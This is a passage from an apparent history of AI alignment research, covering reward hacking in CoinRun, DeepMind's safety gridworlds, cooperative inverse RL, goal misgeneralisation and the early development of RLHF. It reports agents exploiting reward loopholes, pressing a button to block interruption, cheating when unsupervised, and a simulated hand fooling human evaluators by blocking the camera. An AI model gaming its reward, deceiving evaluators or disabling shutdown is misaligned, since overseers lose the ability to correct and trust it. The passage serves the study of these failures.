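Side effects show why these problems are hard to remove one by one. A designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but cannot list everything a robot might break. Penalising every change from the starting state would give the robot a reason to resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising an agent's influence, measured as the information its actions can convey to its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit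 by that measure, because the agent can either press it or not.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave RL as one reason that safety problems were becoming urgent, since an RL agent's actions change the situations it meets next. For scalable oversight, the paper proposed experiments in which an agent sees its reward in only a tenth of its attempts and must infer the rest. It expected a good method to be useful for RL "independent of its relevance to safety", and apparently did not present this gain in capability as something to avoid.

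### The boat race

The best-known example of reward hacking came from a capability test. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players generally try to finish quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for RL systems.

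The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

The agent did not tamper with the score counter, so this was reward hacking without wireheading. Its behavior resembles that of the cleaning robot that tips out its bin to collect the same dirt again, except that the game replaces the targets automatically.

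DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns more easily. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives the difference when it moves from one state to the next. Without discounting, a route that returns to its starting state then earns

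$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)=0$$

because s_n and s_0 are the same state. A boat that circled the lagoon would gain nothing. In CoastRunners, each circle added points.

OpenAI suggested that agents could learn from human demonstrations, from people's evaluations of their play, or from many similar games that share a common-sense aim. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also warned that a reward inferred from other games could be wrong in a new one, for example if the penalty for leaving the road was small in the old games but large in the new one.

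The post does not name the learning algorithm or give the number of training runs, so it does not show how often such failures occur. But it showed an ordinary agent, with no understanding of its designers, finding a loophole they had missed. Researchers still use the example. Laidlaw (2025) opened the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with it.

### Visible reward and hidden performance

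*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, provided controlled tests of this kind of mismatch. Its nine small games cover eight safety problems on grids of at most ten squares by ten. An agent usually loses a point at each step and gets 50 for reaching a goal. Outside DeepMind, Max Harms and others at MIRI helped develop one game, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested another.

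In each game, the agent trains on a visible reward, R, while a hidden performance function, R*, measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a game a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same. In a robustness problem, the difficulty is earning the reward under awkward conditions.

In the off-switch game, the agent has to cross a square that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it until the episode ends at step 100. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 15. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30. The detour always earns 35, so pressing the button scores higher under R. R* counts only episodes without an interruption. In those, the direct route earns 40 and the detour 35, so leaving the off switch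 alone scores higher.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. They ran each algorithm from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

| Game | Temptation or hazard | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | A button that disables interruption | A2C pressed it; Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | A shortcut that pushes a box where the agent cannot move it back | Both ignored the box's position |
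| Absent supervisor | A shortcut that costs 30 points only if a supervisor is present | Both took it when the supervisor was absent |
| Boat race | 3 points for each entry to a marked square in the right direction | Both moved back and forth instead of completing laps |
| Tomato watering | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Whisky and gold | A drink worth 5 points that makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; a modified version did not |
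| Lava world | A bridge one square away from its position in training | Both did badly, averaging −72.5 (Rainbow) and −78.5 (A2C) |
| Friend or foe | A reward hidden by a friend, an enemy or chance | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow eventually failed against the enemy |
| Island | Water that breaks the robot | Both learned to reach the goal, but entered the water more than 100 times |

Rainbow is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn about the best possible policy while following a different one. It therefore ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory had predicted, though only after Leike and colleagues made a small change to the program. The same property led it to drink the whisky. It valued the drink as if it could then walk straight to the gold, although most of its moves would be random. The version modified to use Sarsa, an on-policy learning rule that takes an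 agent's actual behaviour into account, learned to avoid the whisky.

The specification games judge an agent by a score it never sees, which might seem unfair. An agent has no way to know that the bucket only hides the dry tomatoes rather than turning on a sprinkler. Leike and colleagues reply that designers will make such mistakes in practice, and that agents should follow a reward's intent rather than its literal definition. That is a good reason to study the problem, but the agents' failures here are little evidence of how hard the intended goals would be to teach, since nobody had tried to teach them.

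In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) supplied the missing information through a simulated parent, which approved actions in unfamiliar places and compared clips of the agent's behaviour. Their method solved several of the gridworlds, but the "parent" was a program that gave perfect feedback. The result therefore does not show that feedback from real people, who make mistakes and have limited attention, would be good enough. Researchers still use the gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them and adds text versions set in tasks such as moving a database.

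The distinction between specification and robustness also matters for how safety work relates to capability work. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can earn more reward by becoming more robust, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They conclude that safety researchers should probably prioritize specification. Anyone who wants a more capable agent already has a reason to stop it falling into lava, but may see an agent that ignores the tomatoes as a success if it scores well.

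### An agent that doesn't know its reward

A different approach is to leave the agent uncertain about its reward and let it learn from a person as they work together. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse RL, in which an algorithm infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, and saw two flaws in using it to align a robot. A robot that adopts the reward it infers could learn from a person's morning routine to want coffee for itself. Inverse RL also assumes that the person is simply doing the task as efficiently as possible, which leaves out explaining, demonstrating and answering questions.

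They replaced passive observation with a cooperative game between a human, H, and a robot, R:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

S is the set of states, and A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that describes the human's preferences, and the reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) gives both players the same reward. P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it. Because they share the same reward, both players have a reason to help the robot learn θ.

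Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies can depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. The two-player problem then reduces to a problem for a single decision maker who cannot see the whole state. With 100 states and 10 possible values of θ, for example, the reduced problem has 100 × 10 = 1,000 hidden states. It can still be very hard to solve, but RL researchers already have algorithms for problems of this type.

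In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected expert behaviour would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

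Making staples brings a total of 92(1 − θ) over the two turns and mixing brings 51, so mixing beats staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By the same reasoning, it beats paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert working alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, and the robot did better when the demonstrations were designed to teach.

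Like Dewey's value learner, the robot needs a rule for what counts as evidence about its goal. Here, the rule connects what people do with what they want. In the simulations, the robot learned best when it expected the human to be good but not perfect at the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that when the two players misjudge each other, they do better if the human acts to teach and the robot takes the actions literally than if the human simply does the task and the robot expects teaching.

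Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow the human half of the optimal plan. Amodei and colleagues, who had suggested using the approach to avoid side effects, thought that practical systems with a rich enough model of people were a long way off. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used a simpler method, fitting a reward model to people's choices between clips of an agent's behaviour.

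### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents perform on new levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right.

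In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving right and going for the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not train the agent to prefer the coin. Yudkowsky had pointed out a similar gap in the training data for Hibbard's recogniser.

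Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from simply failing to cope with new conditions. Their formal test compares two explanations for a path τ through an environment:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The first quantity is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function R would produce the path, averaged over the possible functions with weights η. The second is the probability that a "device" d, a fixed rule for responding to observations, would produce it. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its path is still more likely to have come from an agent than from a device. Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated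 a 0.9999 probability that paths to the wrong goal came from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for wandering paths. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin more than half the time.

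Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent was pursuing instead. Their algorithm, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic had learned to value the wall and gave its highest estimate just in front of it, but the actor had learned to go right and kept moving through the wall in all 114 cases.

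Agents made different mistakes in other games. One agent, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to reach a yellow line and, when later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and was trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

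Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved CoinRun agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Adding this variety was easy, but the researchers already knew which two goals they had to separate. A designer who doesn't know what goal a system has learned instead of the intended one cannot tell which situations to add to its training.

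Designers would also need different checks to catch the boat's failure and the CoinRun agent's. The boat earned a high score by doing the wrong thing, so a designer would have to watch how it played. The CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted in training and lost reward only when conditions changed, so watching it in the original levels would not have revealed the problem.

### From small agents to large systems

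Studying these failures in small agents took few resources. A CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and Langosco and colleagues met through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, rather than at a large company. The researchers took their game and algorithm from capability research but did not need its strongest models. There is little sign that the gridworlds or the CoinRun tests advanced capabilities much, although capability researchers also want agents that cope with new conditions.

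The experiments do not show how often such failures would occur in large systems, because the researchers chose games in which they expected them. The absent-supervisor game showed that training would reinforce different behaviour depending on whether the supervisor was there, but the game gave the agent this information, and a real system would have to work out whether anyone was watching. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and that simple grids omit any problems that come from complexity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original five problems with real-world cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

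A large language model also differs from a CoinRun agent in what it has learned before RL begins. Its training text includes a great deal about what people mean by their instructions, which might help it infer the intended goal, whereas a small agent receives only colours and positions. The text also covers rewards, tests and supervision, so the model could form goals that a CoinRun agent could not represent.

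The experiments on small agents also did not settle the dispute over whether RL produces systems that seek reward. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall fits Turner's view, since it was following neither the coin nor its own critic's estimate of reward. The agents that put a bucket over their heads took control of the signal that set their reward, but they could come across the bucket through random moves, so training could reinforce its use directly. A2C, Rainbow and PPO learn without planning through a model of the world, so none of these experiments tested the capable planner that Cohen and colleagues had in mind.

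## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which described a way to train agents without writing a reward. A person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

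Christiano and colleagues note that their method could count as a special case of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. This restriction makes the problem much easier because the agent needs only a model of how people choose between two clips, not a theory of how they plan or teach.

### Three processes side by side

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run at the same time, and none waits for the others to finish.

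1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or says that the two are impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, leaving out the pairs that the person could not compare.

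The first process supplies behaviour to the second, the second supplies comparisons to the third, and the third supplies an updated reward to the first.

The reward model reduces the human time needed for training. Deep RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody could score all of it. In the Atari experiments, an agent took 50 million steps. A person compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, and so saw at most 5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps. That is about 0.55 per cent of the total, and the reward model scored the rest.

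The system trains several reward models, usually three, on different random samples of the comparisons and averages their predictions. To find informative comparisons, it draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person those on which the models disagree most. This selection method worked less well than Christiano and colleagues had hoped, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

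### From a choice to a reward

The reward model has to turn "this clip is better" into a number for every moment of behaviour. It does so with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and r̂(o, a) is the model's predicted reward for taking action a after observation o. The left side is the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

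Suppose the cleaning robot picks up some dirt in the first clip and wanders in the second, and the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73 per cent chance that the person will prefer the first clip. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and the system rescales the predictions to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

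Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers will favour the first clip, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71 per cent. This assumption matters most when the model's prediction is close to certain. If the sums differed by 10, the plain formula would give the worse clip about a one in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and a single mistaken answer would count as overwhelming evidence that the model was wrong. With random answers included, that probability never falls below 5 per cent.

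Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the person's answers:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{D}\big[\mu\log p+(1-\mu)\log(1-p)\big]$$

D is the set of recorded comparisons, and p is the predicted probability, after the 10 per cent allowance, that the person will prefer the first clip. μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the comparison adds −log 0.71, or about 0.35, to the loss if the person chose the first clip, and −log 0.29, or about 1.23, if they chose the second. The second choice therefore leads to a larger change in the rewards the model predicts for the two clips.

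A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip made it better. Over many comparisons, though, the reward model can learn that the person tends to prefer clips in which dirt goes into the bin, and can start to assign reward to that moment. The policy then receives a reward at every step, even though the person only compared whole clips.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. In the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons also did much better than one that learned to predict scores, even when a program supplied exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. Showing people single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result.

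### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure how well the method worked. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped telling the agents when an episode had ended, because a robot whose episode ends whenever it falls can learn from that alone that falling is bad.

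Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm gave most of the feedback. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for three further tasks, which had no predefined reward to hide from the agent.

| Task | Comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | 700 each | Roughly 35 to 60 minutes each | Close to ordinary RL with the true reward |
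| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | About 5 hours each | Mixed |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Under an hour | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | About an hour | Mostly kept level, but changes of background confused it |

The team also ran the experiments with a program that replaced the person and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except in one task where they were more useful. The contractors in that task had instructions to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, and this guided learning better than the original reward's small bonus for staying upright. With 1,400 of the program's answers,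 agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it gave some credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

The Atari games were harder. On Pong and BeamRider, agents trained with 3,300 of the program's answers matched ordinary RL or came close. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a good deal but did not match it. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary RL. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

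Each of these results with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences between the games mean little. The broad finding is more secure because it draws on fifteen tasks. On most of them, a few hours of comparisons by people who knew nothing about the algorithm could replace a written reward.

The backflip best illustrates what the method is for. A person can recognise a good backflip at once but would struggle to define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience while the evaluator spent less than an hour answering questions. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand. It worked, but they, having trained both robots, judged by eye that the flip was much less elegant.

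Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were so close, further savings in feedback would not make training much cheaper.

### Feedback that stops too early

A learned reward can be wrong in the same ways as a hand-written one. In one test, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots.

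In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain how reward hacking can arise when the reward is learned. The agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate the reward in situations that nobody has judged. Some estimates are too high, and the agent learns the behaviour that produces them. It is exploiting the network's errors rather than a designer's mistake. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem with Hibbard's smile recogniser.

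The three processes offer a partial remedy, because when the agent finds a behaviour that the model overrates, clips of it start to reach the person, who can mark them down. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), another team from DeepMind and OpenAI, tested how much this matters. They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them from a program with access to the game's score. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, which helped greatly in games where random exploration almost never finds a reward. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, Pong and Enduro.

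Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from their best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though they had a finished reward model from the first step, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They found loopholes in the reward model, and the reward they earned from it rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed. This reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, the true score dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially if the feedback contained mistakes.

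This is good evidence that continuing feedback helps, at least in Atari. It also matters for later work on language models, because the usual training recipe is closer to the frozen condition. As Lambert and colleagues describe it, developers first train the reward model by itself and then optimise the language model against it. Developers later tried to limit the damage with a KL penalty, which deducts more reward the further the language model moves from where it started.

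Ibarz and colleagues could detect the hacking because they could compare the predicted reward with each game's true score. The method is intended for tasks that have no such score, where a person has to notice that something is wrong.

### Faults in the feedback itself

Continuing feedback cannot help if the evaluator misjudges what they see. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and the hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward model had correctly predicted the evaluator's answers. More such answers would have reinforced this behavior, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

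The simulated hand came across a position that looked good on camera, and training reinforced it. Deceiving a person this way required no understanding of people.

Ibarz and colleagues found less dramatic faults when they replaced their program with human contractors. The contractors got 5 to 10 per cent of their answers wrong, which made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the person comparing clips marked down those in which the character died, even though dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. People also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This produced what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless moves.

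In Pong and Breakout, the person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore sometimes gain by missing the ball, because play would restart with an easy hit. This is the same failure as the bin-tipping robot's, except that it came from human judgement instead of a badly written formula.

One difficulty is that a single comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model gives one point for each piece of dirt collected, and people always prefer a clip of the robot standing still to one of it tipping out its bin. The model could match these preferences by subtracting half a point for tipping, but the robot would still gain by tipping out three pieces and collecting them again. A clip long enough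 to show the whole cycle could correct this. If people preferred standing still to that clip, the model would have to give the cycle a total below zero, so the penalty for tipping would have to be more than three points. But the longer a cheating strategy takes to produce a gain, the less likely it is that a clip of one or two seconds will show all of it. The contractors were also told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation.

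### What the method borrowed

Almost everything in the system except the comparisons came from capability research. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. For Atari they used A2C, the algorithm that Leike and colleagues tested in their gridworlds a few months later. They ran both through OpenAI Gym and kept the settings that already worked well for ordinary RL, except the one that controlled how much TRPO explored. The method still worked when Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with a descendant of DeepMind's original Atari program, which works quite differently.

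Researchers can therefore attach the reward model to whatever RL algorithm is best at the time. Christiano (2017) had planned for this in slides from January 2017, which sketch an aligned agent as a short piece of code. The first line is "from capabilities import RL", which in Python would load a tool that someone else has written. The next line begins to define a "hopefully_aligned_agent", and Christiano describes producing the reward function as the key challenge. Under this plan, alignment researchers rely on other people to supply a powerful learning method and do not need to invent a safer one.

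Researchers had also trained agents from human judgement before 2017. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve of its latest action and another to disapprove. The agent builds a model that predicts the trainer's approval and takes the action with the highest prediction. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) report that nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way. By their third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. None of the other learning methods in the comparison had cleared more than about five by then, although the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, after a few thousand games.

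Knox and Stone wanted to reduce the number of costly trials, since a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers, and to let people who can't program teach a machine. These practical reasons for learning a model of human approval were unconnected with misaligned superintelligence, and the work appeared some years before safety researchers took up the idea.

A TAMER agent seeks only immediate approval and relies on the trainer to think about the long term. The 2017 agents maximised predicted reward over many steps, as RL agents normally do. This lets an agent discover strategies its trainer would never have thought of, but it also gives the agent more ways to exploit a mistake in the reward model. The feedback differs too. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, which would change what an approving key press means. A choice between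 two clips depends less on the trainer's standards.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the basic approach of two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, in which people compared whole runs on much simpler tasks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, also presents the 2017 method as an extension of earlier preference-based RL to deep networks. Christiano and colleagues claimed the increase in scale as their main contribution. Their robots had dozens of moving parts, while the earlier ones had at most four, and their Atari agents learned from the screen without any features chosen by hand.

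### Two aims and one project

The 2017 paper gives a capability reason for the work before a safety reason. It opens by saying that deep RL had succeeded mainly in areas with a well-defined reward, and that overcoming this limit would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". It then describes the danger that a simple reward will produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they want, and mentions recent concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". The conclusion describes the results as a step towards practical uses of deep RL.

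In public, the two companies emphasised safety. OpenAI introduced the method as a step towards building safe AI systems and invited readers to join its safety team. The Register also presented it as safety work in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

These aims are compatible, and both faced the same obstacle. Nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg, one of the paper's examples. A company that wants a kitchen robot cannot train one with ordinary RL, and a safety researcher worries about what the robot will do if it is trained on a crude substitute. A reward learned from people would help with both problems. In 2017 the gain in capability was modest, since most of the agents only matched what RL could already do when given a score.

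Christiano pursued the method mainly for what it would make possible for alignment. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, says he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI. Looking back in 2023, Christiano wrote that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties that might be fatal. People may be unable to judge the consequences of a system's actions, and a system could behave well until it has the chance to cause a disaster too quickly for anyone to correct it.

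Few people wanted to discuss these possible later failures with Christiano, because most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons. The project was meant to answer that objection. Christiano considered using only simulated feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from an affordable number of answers, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

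Christiano's more ambitious proposals also needed this step first. In the January 2017 slides, an expert trains a weak agent, the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed a related plan, iterated amplification, for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method builds up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. These plans all require a system to learn from an overseer whose time is expensive. Christiano recalls that OpenAI could not build anything more elaborate than RLHF at the time.

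He gave this explanation after the release of ChatGPT, in an essay defending RLHF research against critics who thought it had done more harm than good, so he had a reason to present his motives favourably. Older documents support the main point. A grant summary published by the Future of Life Institute (Kumar, 2016) already describes his concern that human control would become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grew more capable. The 2017 paper also focuses mostly on the cost of human feedback, and estimates that a separate reward model cuts human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand. These sources don't show how widespread the doubts about human feedback were.

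DeepMind's safety researchers soon based a wider research programme on the same approach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the problem of making agents follow their users' intentions into learning a reward from the user's feedback and then training a policy with RL to maximise it. Christiano, meanwhile, wanted to try the method on language models, where almost nothing people want from a system comes with a score.

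## Taking the method to language models, 2018 to 2020

Christiano first tried to train a language model from human preferences in mid-2017, when he built a prototype with Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's language models. It used long short-term memory networks, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a working version in the first half of 2018 and an early prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both dates proved far too optimistic.

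Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to begin with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and he was more confident than Christiano that language was the most important area to work on. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the model the team would train. GPT-2 is a transformer, a newer type of network that can draw directly on every earlier token in a text.

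### A reward that penalises drift

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The model either continued a passage from a book in a particular style or summarised a news article or Reddit post. Hired labellers read each passage and picked the best of four candidate texts, which gave more information per reading than a choice between two.

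The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a whole text. It was trained with a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a text that scores 1 has a 48 per cent chance of being preferred over three that score 0.

PPO, the algorithm behind the CoinRun agents, then trained the language model on 2 million texts. The reward was not the score alone but

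$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the passage, y is the text the model writes and r is the reward model's score. ρ(y | x) is the probability that the original model would write y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write it. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β, which lowers the reward for a text that has become much more likely than it was under the original model.

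Suppose the model can write two summaries of the same article. The reward model gives summary A a score of 2, and training has made it 100 times as likely as before. Summary B scores 2.6, but the original model would almost never have written it, and training has made it a billion times as likely as before.

| | Score r | π/ρ | R at β = 0.1 | R at β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2.0 | 100 | 1.54 | 1.86 |
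| Summary B | 2.6 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.53 | 1.98 |

A receives more reward at β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, but B receives more at 0.03, which they used for Reddit posts. When they removed the penalty in a test, the model produced high-scoring gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/ρ) over the texts that the model now writes, and it measures, in nats, how far training has moved the model. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats. At 10 nats over a 24-token continuation, each token was, on average, about one and a half times as likely as before training.

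For a fixed reward, the best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form:

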